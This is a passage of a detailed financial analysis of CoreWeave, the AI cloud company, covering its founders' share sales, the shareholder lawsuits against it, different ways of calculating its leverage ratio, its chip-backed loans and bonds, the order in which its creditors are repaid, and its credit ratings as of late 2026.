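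Intrator and his company Omnadora sold 307,692 shares for about $27.4 million that same day. This was about 0.6% of the shares he had held in April, so he still had far more money invested in the strategy than he took out. He had sold exactly the same number on July 28, although the price had risen by about a third in the two weeks between the sales. Someone trading on inside information would have had good reason to sell fewer shares at the lower price and more at the higher one, or to hold off in July if they knew a recovery was coming. One would expect a fixed schedule to produce equal sales like these.

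Informed selling would be more likely if insiders adopted plans or raised the plans' limits shortly before bad news, sold mostly in the weeks before the stock fell, or canceled plans before it rose. A fair test would also compare CoreWeave's returns after the sales with those of similar companies. The stock's fall after many of the sales is weak evidence, because other AI infrastructure stocks fell too and founders can't be expected to sell only before their shares go up.

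By these standards, the evidence for informed selling is weak. Intrator's regular sales and Venturo's Wednesday sales fit diversification well, and McBee adopted his March plan before the share price rose. The main uncertainty is over Venturo's other sales in the second quarter of 2026, worth about $600 million. They were very well timed, and outsiders can't tell without the terms of his plans whether he set a sensible price target in 2025 or had inside information. Daniel Taylor, who co-wrote *Gaming the System*, said the simple remedy for such cases was to "just disclose everything" about a plan when adopting it.

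Founders' sales can affect other shareholders regardless of why the founders sell or what they know. Ehsan pointed out that their regular selling adds to the supply of shares at a time when buyers are scarce.

### Lawsuits

No lawsuit or official inquiry specifically about the founders' share sales is publicly known. Shareholders have sued CoreWeave, but for allegedly exaggerating how much data center capacity it could deliver.

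Raymond Masaitis, an investor, filed that case in federal court in New Jersey on January 12, 2026, and seeks to represent other shareholders in a class action. He claims that the company's statements about demand and its agreement to buy Core Scientific, a data center company, raised the stock price before a series of disclosures lowered it in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026). The case covers people who bought shares between March 28 and December 15, 2025, according to Glancy Law's *CoreWeave, Inc*, a notice from a law firm that represents investors.

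Other shareholders filed three derivative suits in February and March, based on substantially the same allegations. They are suing officers and directors on CoreWeave's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. The court combined the three suits on April 1. In its May report, CoreWeave said that all the claims were without merit, that it had set aside no money for them and that it could not estimate a possible loss.

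The founders' sales could still come up in these cases. Plaintiffs in securities fraud suits have to show that the defendants acted knowingly or recklessly, and they often point to large insider sales as a motive. Most of the founders' $0.9 billion of sales in 2025 fell within the period the class action covers. McBee sold $426 million of shares in the third quarter, just before the run of bad news that, according to Masaitis, began on October 30.

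The plan dates would help the defense. If McBee used a Rule 10b5-1 plan for those sales, he decided on them by July 2, nearly four months before October 30, and the plaintiffs would have to show that he already knew of the capacity problems then. Intrator adopted his plan on November 20, 2025, less than four weeks before the class period ended, but he could not sell under it until February 18, 2026, at the earliest, two months after the period ended. Even if he knew in November about news that came out by mid-December, he could not have used the plan to profit from it.

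Shareholders can also sue over insider selling itself under state law, and two Delaware cases suggest that outcomes can differ widely. In January 2026 a judge allowed a suit against directors of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to continue, although an internal investigation had cleared them. The suit alleges that they used confidential information to avoid more than $1 billion in losses by selling over $2.9 billion of stock when the company went public in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Coinbase Directors Face Insider Suit for Now* (2026).

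In April 2025, the same court had dismissed a case over insider sales at the software company Palantir. According to Morris James' *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Karp* (2025), shareholders who sue on a company's behalf without first asking its board to act must show that at least half of the directors could not have judged the claim impartially. The Palantir shareholders failed to show this. A similar suit over CoreWeave would have to meet that requirement before any court considered what the founders knew. It would also have to address the selling plans, whereas the Coinbase directors sold at the time of the listing.

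## How the 6.3 leverage ratio is calculated

Leverage compares what a company owes with what it earns in a year. The projection for CoreWeave concerned total debt with no deduction for cash, which is known as gross leverage:

gross leverage = total debt ÷ one year's adjusted EBITDA

A leverage ratio of 6.3 means CoreWeave would need more than six years of adjusted EBITDA to repay its debt, even if it spent nothing on interest, tax or new chips.

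The Motley Fool reported on October 17, 2026 that the ratio would reach 6.3 by the end of the year. It is unclear who made the projection or what debt and earnings figures it used. One possible source is the research firm Morningstar, whose analyst Luke Yang published a report headed "CoreWeave's Use of Leverage Raises Investor Concerns" on October 15, according to Morningstar's *CRWV* page. The date and subject fit, but nothing else links the number to Yang.

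Anyone can calculate the ratio for past quarters from CoreWeave's accounts. The answer depends heavily on which year's earnings they use.

### Two ways to measure a year's earnings

One method takes the latest quarter's adjusted EBITDA and multiplies it by four. The other adds up the last four quarters.

CoreWeave had $35,068 million of debt on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026. Its adjusted EBITDA for the second quarter was $1,510 million, or $6,040 million annualized, which gives gross leverage of 5.8. Adjusted EBITDA for the twelve months to June was $4,400 million, which gives leverage of 8.0. That total is the $3,093 million that CoreWeave (2026) reported for all of 2025, minus $1,360 million for the first half of that year, plus $2,667 million for the first half of 2026.

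The table repeats the calculation for each quarter of 2026, with the end of 2025 for comparison. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| End of | Total debt | Adjusted EBITDA, quarter | Adjusted EBITDA, last 12 months | Leverage, quarter times four | Leverage, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 21,373 | 898 | 3,093 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| March 2026 | 25,149 | 1,157 | 3,643 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
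| June 2026 | 35,068 | 1,510 | 4,400 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| September 2026 | about 47,000 | about 2,150 | about 5,700 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

*CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years*, by Cape Fear Advisors, takes the March debt, which is the principal owed, from the company's quarterly report. The September earnings are an estimate that assumes adjusted EBITDA was about 59% of revenue, as in the second quarter. If the actual margin was a percentage point higher or lower, the 5.5 ratio would change by about 0.1.

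CoreWeave's debt more than doubled in the first nine months of the year. Over that period, its leverage ratio fell slightly when calculated by the quarterly method but rose from 6.9 to 8.2 when calculated by the twelve-month method.

Some published figures for June differ a little. Edwards (2026), in Fortune's interview with a CoreWeave investor, put total debt at $35.6 billion, which gives 5.9 on the quarterly method. The extra half a billion may be discounts and fees that companies usually subtract from debt on the balance sheet. More seriously, the article presents six-month revenue of $4.6 billion and a six-month net loss of $1.4 billion as second-quarter figures. The quarter's revenue was $2.6 billion and its net loss was $0.6 billion. A reader who treated six months of earnings as one quarter's and multiplied by four would get leverage of about 3.3, far too low.

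### Why growth separates the two results

CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA rose by 30% between the first and second quarters of 2026. If a company's adjusted EBITDA grew at that rate every quarter and reached $100 in the latest one, the three earlier quarters would have been about $77, $59 and $46. The twelve-month total would be $282, while four times the latest quarter would be $400. Dividing the same debt by the twelve-month total would therefore give a leverage ratio 42% higher. If the company weren't growing, both methods would give the same ratio.

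The twelve-month method suits CoreWeave poorly because it compares today's debt with earnings from when the company had far fewer chips. Its debt in June had paid for equipment that earned nothing in the autumn of 2025. But multiplying one quarter's earnings by four assumes that CoreWeave will keep earning at that rate for a year, and lenders can't be sure it will.

Even the quarterly method counts some debt before the matching revenue, because customers pay only once the chips are working. At the end of March, $9.6 billion of CoreWeave's $40.9 billion of property and equipment, measured at cost, was still under construction, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If CoreWeave had borrowed all of that $9.6 billion, its debt on working equipment would have been $15.6 billion, or only 3.4 times annualized earnings. The true figure was higher, because CoreWeave also used shareholders' money and customers'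 advance payments to buy equipment.

This is the best argument for not being alarmed by a ratio of 5 or 6, but it has limits. By the time one batch of chips starts to bring in revenue, CoreWeave has borrowed for the next, so the ratio will fall to the lower level only if the company slows its expansion. A data center that opens late also raises leverage, even if the customer eventually pays in full, because the debt is there from the start.

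### What 6.3 would imply for year-end debt

In November, CoreWeave forecast revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, which leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the fourth quarter. At a 59% margin, adjusted EBITDA would be about $2.7 billion to $2.9 billion for the quarter and $7.6 billion to $7.7 billion for the year.

A leverage ratio of 6.3 would mean about $48 billion of debt if it is based on full-year earnings, or $69 billion to $74 billion if it is based on fourth-quarter earnings multiplied by four. To reach the higher range, CoreWeave would have to borrow at least $22 billion, net of repayments, in three months, after adding about $12 billion in the third quarter. So whoever made the projection most likely divided year-end debt by full-year earnings.

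CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September. The latest accounts available in mid-October showed only about $35 billion of debt, so a forecast in the high forties for December would have seemed reasonable then. If CoreWeave added another $12 billion by December, its leverage would be about 7.7 on full-year earnings, or 5.2 on fourth-quarter earnings times four. The 6.3 projection was probably based on full-year earnings, and it now looks low unless CoreWeave borrowed very little in the last three months of the year. The company expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits from customers over the three months from November, which could reduce its need to borrow.

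### What counts as debt

How earnings are calculated is only one source of disagreement. The next table uses the June 2026 accounts and changes one definition at a time.

| Definition | Amount owed, $ billions | Leverage, quarter times four | Leverage, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total debt | 35.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Total debt minus unrestricted cash | 29.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Total debt minus non-recourse debt | 31.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
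| Total debt plus operating leases | 51.4 | 8.5 | 11.7 |
| Total debt, with stock pay treated as a cost | 35.1 | 6.5 | 9.3 |

Analysts often deduct cash from debt because a company could use it to repay debt the next day. Deducting CoreWeave's cash makes the company look safer than it is, because it will soon spend the money on chips. It had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash in June, less than it had spent on property and equipment in the previous three months. *CoreWeave's Demand is There, $41.6B of Corporate Debt Remains* (Sirois, 2026) reported that its cash was down to $4.12 billion by the end of September.

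Leases make the largest difference to the ratio. CoreWeave rents many of its data centers, and its operating lease liabilities, the present value of rent it has agreed to pay, rose from $8.2 billion in December to $16.3 billion in June. Rent is as binding as interest, so there is a good case for counting these liabilities as debt. But adjusted EBITDA is calculated after deducting rent, so adding the leases to debt without adding the rent back to earnings counts the rent twice.

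CoreWeave's cash flow statement lists $198 million of non-cash lease expense for the second quarter, which is probably just part of the full cost of the leases. Adding back that amount lowers the quarterly ratio from 8.5 to 7.5, and adding back the full cost would lower it further. A fair ratio that includes leases is therefore below 7.5, but still well above the 5.8 for debt alone.

OpenCapital's *CoreWeave, Inc. CRWV Net debt / EBITDA* shows how much these choices together can change the ratio. The data site gave net leverage of 10.6 for the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.2 a year earlier. It listed $35.1 billion of total debt, about $10 billion more than CoreWeave had borrowed by then, so it must have included leases. Subtracting $3.3 billion of cash leaves $31.8 billion. Operating results for the previous twelve months, with depreciation and amortization added back but not stock pay,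 were $3.0 billion. Dividing $31.8 billion by $3.0 billion gives 10.6. CoreWeave's debt without leases happened to be $35.1 billion three months later, so the two debt figures are easy to confuse.

### Why some reports say $47 billion and others $41.6 billion

Reports on CoreWeave's third-quarter results gave its debt at the end of September as either almost $47 billion or $41.6 billion. Sirois used the lower number and called it "corporate debt" without defining the term. The difference of a little over $5 billion is almost certainly non-recourse debt, meaning loans whose lenders can claim only a subsidiary's assets, not those of the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc.

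Much of CoreWeave's borrowing is through delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which a subsidiary draws in stages to pay for chips. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the parent guarantees all of these loans except DDTL 4.0 and the part of DDTL 3.0 owed by one of that loan's two borrowers. The newsletter also lists how much CoreWeave owed on each loan in June and September, so the explanation can be tested.

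In June, the balance sheet showed $31.4 billion of debt with recourse to the parent and $3.7 billion without. Over the next three months, the three oldest chip loans fell by $1.1 billion, and the newer ones, excluding DDTL 4.0, rose by $3.3 billion. The parent added $8.1 billion of debt in convertible notes, supplier financing and bank credit. These changes bring the debt with recourse to $41.7 billion, very close to Sirois's number.

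DDTL 4.0 grew by $1.7 billion to $4.6 billion over the same period. Adding that increase to June's non-recourse debt gives $5.4 billion, which brings the total to $47.1 billion. The small remaining differences could come from fees or from changes in the unguaranteed part of DDTL 3.0, which this calculation treats as constant.

Using the lower debt figure, September leverage would be about 4.8 on the quarterly method instead of 5.5. That ratio is too low, because the earnings still include revenue from chips bought with the non-recourse loans, and those lenders have first claim on that revenue. A proper ratio for the parent would leave out both the loans and the earnings from those chips, but CoreWeave's results releases don't break down adjusted EBITDA that way.

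### Interest coverage

Leverage doesn't depend on the interest rate, so two companies with the same ratio can owe very different amounts of interest each year. Interest coverage accounts for this by dividing adjusted EBITDA by interest. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. Adjusted EBITDA for the last two quarters of 2026 is again estimated using a 59% margin, and the final row uses the company's interest forecast.

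| Quarter | Net interest expense | Adjusted EBITDA | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 264 | 607 | 2.3 |
| April to June 2025 | 267 | 753 | 2.8 |
| July to September 2025 | 310 | 835 | 2.7 |
| October to December 2025 | 388 | 898 | 2.3 |
| January to March 2026 | 536 | 1,157 | 2.2 |
| April to June 2026 | 640 | 1,510 | 2.4 |
| July to September 2026 | 846 | about 2,150 | about 2.5 |
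| October to December 2026 | 1,050 to 1,150 | about 2,750 to 2,900 | 2.4 to 2.8 |

CoreWeave's interest bill more than tripled between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but earnings grew slightly faster. Interest coverage, the ratio of earnings to interest, has stayed between 2.2 and 2.8 over that period. It was 3.4 for all of 2024, so earnings cover interest by a smaller margin than before the company went public, though there is no sign of a steady decline since then.

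These figures leave out some interest. When a company borrows to build something, accounting rules let it add the interest during construction to the cost of the asset. CoreWeave did this with $97 million of interest in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Including that interest would lower coverage for the quarter from 2.2 to 1.8.

Coverage also excludes principal. In June, $7.5 billion of CoreWeave's debt was due within twelve months. At the second quarter's rate, adjusted EBITDA minus interest came to about $3.5 billion a year, less than half of what was due. The company could comfortably pay the interest, but it would need growth, customers' advance payments or new borrowing to repay the principal on time.

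The interest forecast for the fourth quarter is further reason to think that year-end leverage will be above the projected 6.3 on full-year earnings. CoreWeave's $846 million of interest in the third quarter was about 8.2% a year on its average debt of roughly $41 billion. At that rate, $48 billion of debt would cost about $990 million a quarter. The forecast of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion suggests average debt of $51 billion to $56 billion, although some of the increase may be interest that no longer counts as a construction cost once new data centers open.

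Higher interest rates would reduce coverage. Yang told Fortune (2026) in April that the rate neoclouds pay is critical to whether their business model is viable. On $47 billion of debt, each extra percentage point costs $470 million a year. At third-quarter earnings, one point would lower CoreWeave's coverage from about 2.5 to 2.2, and two points would lower it to 2.0. Not all of the debt would be affected immediately, since fixed-rate bonds get more expensive only when the company has to replace them.

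### What lenders usually accept

OpenCapital says that lenders often limit debt, after deducting cash, to around 3 to 4 times EBITDA. CoreWeave was above that range in June on either method, at 4.9 or 6.7. But the site gives no source for this rule of thumb, which is for companies in general, and notes that limits vary by industry. There seems to be no established standard for neoclouds, which are a new kind of borrower. Comparisons with the large cloud providers don't help much either. OpenCapital put Microsoft's net leverage at 0.5 and Amazon's at 0.9, but both have large, profitable businesses that can pay for much of their expansion.

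Some of CoreWeave's lenders use a different test. For two of its older chip loans, DDTL 2.0 and DDTL 2.1, they compare the cash expected from customer contracts with the principal and interest still owed, as Cape Fear Advisors explained. The target ratio is 1.40, so if the remaining payments on a loan came to $1 billion, the contracts behind it would need to bring in an expected $1.4 billion. When the ratio is too low, CoreWeave must repay principal faster to restore it. The lenders also limit the debt to a share of the chips' depreciated cost, and the stricter of the two tests determines the payment.

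A lender with that protection can accept company-wide leverage well above 4, because it relies on particular customers' payments and has first claim on them. Holders of the parent's unsecured bonds have no such claim and depend on what is left across the whole company, so a ratio of 6 or 8 measures their risk more directly.

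## Who lends to CoreWeave and who is repaid first

CoreWeave owed almost $47 billion at the end of September 2026, and some of its lenders are much better protected than others. Lenders whose loans are secured by particular chips and contracts are paid from those contracts before the parent company, CoreWeave, Inc., receives anything. Bondholders have a general claim on the parent, which depends largely on the money its subsidiaries can send it. Shareholders, including the founders, are paid last.

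### How a chip loan works

CoreWeave had seven delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) at the end of September. The largest is DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan that the subsidiary CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII signed on March 30, 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026). MUFG and Morgan Stanley arranged it. The collateral includes contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

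The parent sells the chips to the subsidiary, which borrows in stages to pay for them. Cape Fear Advisors found that the lenders will finance up to 90% of the equipment's cost, and the parent has to provide the rest. The subsidiary can keep drawing until June 30, 2027, and had drawn $4.6 billion by the end of September. It pays 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount, or about $20 million a year at the September level.

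About $4.5 billion of the loan has a floating interest rate, set at 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight loans in dollars. The other $4.0 billion has a fixed rate, set at 2 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds. CoreWeave put the fixed rate at about 5.9% when the loan closed. Arranging the loan cost $142 million in fees, or 1.7% of its full size.

Once the chips are working, Meta's payments go into an account at U.S. Bank, which also holds the collateral for the lenders. The money leaves the account in a fixed order. Power, rent and other running costs come first, because the chips would stop earning money without them. Interest comes next, then principal, and the parent company gets what is left.

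CoreWeave's quarterly report for March describes several further protections. The subsidiary must set aside enough cash to cover about three months of running costs, interest and principal. After the drawing period ends, it must also hedge at least 95% of its expected floating-rate debt, using contracts that offset changes in interest rates. It faces limits on other borrowing, selling assets and paying dividends to the parent.

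The subsidiary will repay principal every month, starting no later than mid-2027 even if a data center is late, and must pay off any remainder when the loan matures in March 2032. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take its assets or its shares. Taking the shares would give them the whole business, with the chips and the Meta contract still together, which is probably worth more than the used chips alone.

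DDTL 4.0 is non-recourse debt, apart from limited guarantees by the parent of a kind that usually covers misconduct such as fraud.

### How the terms have changed since 2023

CoreWeave's first chip loan, DDTL 1.0, dates from 2023 and still costs about 15% a year including fees. Also with fees included, DDTL 2.0 cost 11% in March 2026, DDTL 2.1 and DDTL 3.0 cost 9%, and DDTL 4.0 cost 7%. Luke Yang, the Morningstar analyst, told Fortune in April that the steadily improving rates and ratings showed that creditors were becoming more comfortable with neoclouds.

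The group of lenders also broadened. According to CoreWeave, at least ten banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Société Générale, took part in DDTL 3.0 in 2025, at an interest rate 4 percentage points over SOFR.

But margins have been higher on the loans since April. In May, CoreWeave signed the $3.1 billion DDTL 5.0 at a margin of 4.5 points, twice the floating margin on DDTL 4.0. The company reported that strong demand had already lowered the margin by half a point (CoreWeave, 2026). In August, it closed DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan, at a margin of 5.5 points.

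Much of the difference comes from the customers. DDTL 5.0 pays for equipment for two large companies that lack investment-grade ratings, which means rating agencies consider them a significant credit risk. The contracts behind DDTL 5.5 end before the loan does, so its lenders also depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for chips that will be a few years old by then.

A better test is to compare loans that rely on the same customer. In December, CoreWeave was arranging DDTL 4.5, which also relies on a Meta contract, at 3 percentage points over SOFR. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, noted that this was 0.75 points more than on the March loan. CoreWeave's best type of loan became more expensive during 2026, although the two loans finance different sites and lenders may have raised prices for all AI borrowers.

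The repayment rules have also changed. The three oldest loans require quarterly payments. For DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, these depend on the cash expected from contracts and the value of the chips. Through these payments, CoreWeave repaid $1.8 billion of DDTL 2.0 in the first half of 2026 and $394 million in the third quarter. The four newer loans have monthly schedules that the lenders fixed at signing. CoreWeave left the percentages out of the agreements it published, so outsiders can't work out exactly how much principal is due each month.

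DDTL 2.1 has an unusually strict clause, added in September 2025. If CoreWeave agrees to a lower price or a shorter term with certain customers, the loan payments tied to those contracts can't fall below the original schedule without the lenders' consent. CoreWeave would have to cover any shortfall with other money.

### The parent's bonds

CoreWeave has borrowed about $10 billion through ordinary bonds, which it calls senior notes. No particular asset secures them. The two oldest issues are $2.0 billion due in June 2030 and $1.75 billion due in February 2031, and each costs the company about 10% a year including fees.

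The other $6.3 billion dates from 2026. In April, the company sold $2.75 billion of 9.75% notes due in 2031, in two sales a week apart, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026). It increased the first sale by $500 million while marketing it. In June, CoreWeave (2026) priced $1.25 billion of 9.625% notes and €2 billion of 8.5% notes, all due on July 15, 2032.

Together, the notes from April and June cost about $585 million a year in interest. The 9.625% rate is about 3.7 points higher than the fixed rate on DDTL 4.0, which adds $37 million a year per billion dollars borrowed. This is roughly the extra interest CoreWeave pays to borrow on its own credit instead of Meta's, although the two deals were also almost three months apart.

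The euro notes have a lower interest rate but may not be cheaper. If CoreWeave hasn't hedged the currency and the euro rises 10% against the dollar, the dollar value of the principal will grow by about $230 million.

### Convertible notes and capped calls

CoreWeave owes slightly more on convertible notes, about $10.8 billion. Their holders accept much lower interest than other bondholders because they can exchange the notes for shares, or for cash of the same value, if the stock does well. CoreWeave increased its April sale of these notes from $3.0 billion to $3.5 billion (CoreWeave, 2026), and the banks then used an option to buy another $500 million. The $4 billion of notes pay 1.75% and mature in 2032, according to Davis Polk's *CoreWeave $4 billion convertible senior notes offering*. The interest is $70 million a year, while the same amount of 9.75% notes would cost $390 million.

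Besides their low interest rate, the notes have another cost: if the share price rises far enough, converting them dilutes existing shareholders. To limit this dilution, CoreWeave bought capped calls, which are option contracts that pay the company when its stock trades above one price, up to a maximum at a second, higher price.

CoreWeave sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes in September, due in 2033, and paid $566.2 million for accompanying capped calls that cover share prices from $97.85 to $199.70. The lower price is normally the price at which converting the notes becomes worthwhile. If that is true here, the notes convert into about 43 million shares. If the capped calls cover all of those shares, they would work as follows, with amounts in billions of dollars.

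| Share price | Value of the shares above the $4.2 billion owed | Capped calls pay CoreWeave | Cost left for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $150 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| $250 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

The last column leaves out the $566.2 million that CoreWeave spent on the options. That was 13.5% of what it borrowed, or nearly 2% a year over seven years. CoreWeave gets nothing back if the stock stays below $97.85, which is 59% above its October 16 close.

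If the stock doesn't recover, investors will have no reason to convert their debt into shares, and CoreWeave will have to repay the full principal in cash. Selling new shares to raise that cash would also dilute existing shareholders more when the share price is low.

### Equipment finance and the bank credit line

CoreWeave also borrows from its suppliers. Server makers and a software vendor let it pay over time, so it can install equipment before paying for it in full. The balance for which these lenders can claim against the parent company rose from $4.2 billion in June to $6.9 billion in September. In March this type of finance cost about 10% a year, as much as the older bonds, and all of it was due by July 2030.

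The parent also has a revolving credit facility, a bank line it can draw on and repay repeatedly. The limit was $2.5 billion in March, and CoreWeave had drawn $1.2 billion as of September. The banks have first claim on certain assets that secure the line. Part of the line also supports letters of credit, under which a bank promises to pay CoreWeave's landlords if CoreWeave doesn't. CoreWeave also owes Magnetar about $0.3 billion, at a cost of 12%.

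Much of this debt comes due soon. The principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion at the end of June to $11.0 billion at the end of September. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of the $11.0 billion was outside the chip loans, which would leave the parent company to find $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion from other sources.

### The debt at the end of September 2026

The table lists the main debts, in millions of dollars. Balances for the chip loans, supplier finance, credit line and 2033 convertibles come from CoreWeave's third-quarter report, as compiled by Cape Fear Advisors. The other notes are listed at their original amounts. Rates marked "all-in" include fees and date from March. The dollar value of the euro notes is estimated from the company's total note sales for the year.

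| Debt | Amount | Yearly rate | Borrower | Security | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 1,139 | 15% all-in | Subsidiary | Chips and contracts | March 2028 |
| DDTL 2.0 | 2,796 | 11% all-in | Subsidiary | Chips and contracts | August 2030 |
| DDTL 2.1 | 2,494 | 9% all-in | Subsidiary | Chips and contracts | March 2031 |
| DDTL 3.0 | 2,323 | SOFR + 4.00% | Two subsidiaries | Chips and contracts | August 2030 |
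| DDTL 4.0 | 4,583 | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | Subsidiary | Chips and Meta contracts | March 2032 |
| DDTL 5.0 | 2,749 | SOFR + 4.50% | Subsidiary | Chips and contracts | Late 2031 |
| DDTL 5.5 | 1,555 | SOFR + 5.50% | Subsidiary | Chips and shorter contracts | After the contracts end |
| Credit line | 1,200 | 6% all-in | Parent | Certain assets | November 2029 |
| Supplier finance | 6,891 | 10% all-in | Parent liable | Varies | Various dates |
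| 2030 notes | 2,000 | 10% all-in | Parent | None | June 2030 |
| 2031 notes | 1,750 | 10% all-in | Parent | None | February 2031 |
| 9.75% notes | 2,750 | 9.75% | Parent | None | 2031 |
| 9.625% notes | 1,250 | 9.625% | Parent | None | July 2032 |
| 8.5% euro notes | about 2,300 | 8.5% | Parent | None | July 2032 |
| 2031 convertibles | 2,588 | 2% all-in | Parent | None | December 2031 |
| 2032 convertibles | 4,000 | 1.75% | Parent | None | 2032 |
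| 2033 convertibles | 4,200 | — | Parent | None | 2033 |

These add up to about $46.6 billion, or $46.9 billion with the Magnetar loan, which matches the reported total of almost $47 billion.

Between March and September, unsecured notes and convertibles rose from about a quarter of CoreWeave's debt to about 45%, while the chip loans' share fell from 47% to 38%. This shift made the debt riskier for the average lender, apart from any effect of its growth.

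### Guarantees and the order of claims

The parent's bondholders rank behind the chip lenders, even though CoreWeave calls its bonds "senior." Subsidiaries own the chips and contracts that secure the delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), while the parent owns shares in the subsidiaries. If a subsidiary fails, its creditors must be repaid in full before the parent gets anything. Lawyers call the bondholders' position structural subordination.

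Some wholly owned subsidiaries guarantee the June notes, which gives those bondholders a direct claim on the subsidiaries. But DDTL 4.0 restricts its borrower from guaranteeing other debts, so the parent's bondholders can expect to recover money from the Meta chips only after that loan's lenders are repaid.

The parent, in turn, guarantees most of the chip loans, though not DDTL 4.0. If a subsidiary can't repay a guaranteed loan, the lenders first use the subsidiary's cash and chips. They can then claim the rest from the parent, where they compete with the bondholders for the same money. Non-recourse debt was $5.3 billion at the end of September, so the parent was liable for nearly nine-tenths of the total debt.

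Corporate debt also commonly includes a cross-default clause, which lets a lender treat a missed payment on some other debt as a default on its own loan and demand early repayment. Companies often negotiate exceptions for non-recourse subsidiaries. With such an exception, CoreWeave could let DDTL 4.0 default without having to repay its bonds at once. A loan guaranteed by the parent is more dangerous, because failing to honor the guarantee is a default by the parent itself.

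Higher interest rates would first affect the chip loans and the credit line, most of which have floating rates. Together they came to less than $19 billion in September, so a one-percentage-point rise in SOFR would add at most about $190 million a year in interest. The increase would be smaller where CoreWeave has fixed or hedged the rate, but in March the company said it had not hedged most of its variable-rate debt.

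### A made-up shortfall

Suppose a subsidiary has borrowed $1 billion to buy chips for one customer, which pays $400 million a year. Running costs take $100 million, interest $70 million and principal $180 million, leaving $50 million for the parent. The subsidiary has a reserve of $88 million, enough for three months of those costs and payments.

In the first year the customer pays only $300 million. The parent gets nothing, so it has $50 million less for its own interest bill. The subsidiary is still $50 million short on principal, so it takes that amount from the reserve. The subsidiary's lenders receive everything due to them, but shareholders have already lost money.

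At the start of the second year, the customer stops paying altogether, and the subsidiary still owes $820 million. The rest of the reserve pays to keep the chips running while the lenders look for a buyer. They eventually sell the chips for $500 million, which leaves them $320 million short.

The outcome depends on the guarantee. In this example, the parent has $1.2 billion of other assets left after paying its secured lenders, it owes $1 billion on unsecured bonds, and a claim under the guarantee ranks equally with those bonds. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

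| | Non-recourse loan | Loan the parent guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lenders lose | 320 | 29 |
| Bondholders lose | 0 | 91 |
| Shareholders have left | 200 | 0 |

If the parent has not guaranteed its subsidiary's debt, it can let the subsidiary default. The parent loses the chips and whatever it had invested in them, but its bondholders are repaid in full and $200 million remains for shareholders. If the parent has guaranteed the debt, it owes $1.32 billion and has only $1.2 billion to pay it, so every creditor gets about 91 cents on the dollar and shareholders get nothing.

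The outcome would depend most on the resale price of the chips. Customers are most likely to stop paying when demand for AI computing is weak, which is also when used chips would sell for the least. Weak demand could also make several contracts fail at once, and the parent would then face claims under several guarantees.

The founders would share any losses as shareholders. Their Class B shares carry extra votes, but in a liquidation every common share receives the same amount. In the non-recourse case, founders with 16% to 20% of the stock would have $32 million to $40 million of the $200 million left. The $3.3 billion they have already received for shares does not depend on how much CoreWeave's creditors are repaid.

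### Credit ratings and why Meta's contract matters

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investment grade means a rating of BBB− or better from S&P and Fitch, or Baa3 or better from Moody's. Many pension funds and insurers hold mostly investment-grade debt, so a company that earns such a rating can borrow from a larger group of lenders.

The parent company, CoreWeave itself, was rated BB, two notches below investment grade, according to a spring 2026 filing by Applied Digital, which leases data centers to it. S&P moved its outlook on CoreWeave to positive in April, which means it might later raise the rating. CoreWeave has added about $22 billion of debt since the end of March, much of it unsecured. S&P would have expected some of that debt, but an outlook from April is weak evidence about the company's credit at the end of the year.

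In March, DBRS gave DDTL 4.0 a rating of A (low) and Moody's rated it A3, which is five notches above the equivalent of the parent's BB.

A loan to a subsidiary can earn a better rating than the parent company because the agencies look at where the repayment money comes from. For DDTL 4.0, the money comes from Meta through an account the lenders control, and the subsidiary's assets are kept separate from the parent's other debts. The loan still carries some CoreWeave risk because Meta has contracted for working computers, which CoreWeave has to build and run.

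The parent's guarantee adds little to a loan's credit rating. The parent guarantees DDTL 5.0 in full, yet Moody's rated it Ba2 in May, five notches below DDTL 4.0, the March loan. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that only Meta's contract had lifted DDTL 4.0 to investment grade. That slightly overstates the contract's role, because the two loans also differ in structure, but a guarantee from a BB-rated company clearly couldn't make up for weaker customers. DDTL 5.5 received ratings of Ba2 and BB+ in August. Fitch expects to rate DDTL 4.5, the second loan on a Meta contract, A−, equivalent to Moody's A3.

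Applied Digital acted on the same difference when it moved the leases on two data halls from CoreWeave, the parent, to the subsidiary that had borrowed under DDTL 4.0. It told its bondholders that the change was good for them. The subsidiary's rating was only part of the improvement, because Applied Digital also kept a backup guarantee from the parent and obtained a $50 million letter of credit.

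A weak customer can also lower a credit rating. In July 2026, S&P cut the software and cloud company Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and named Oracle's dependence on OpenAI as a key risk. S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contracted revenue.

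## The customer contracts that are meant to repay the debt

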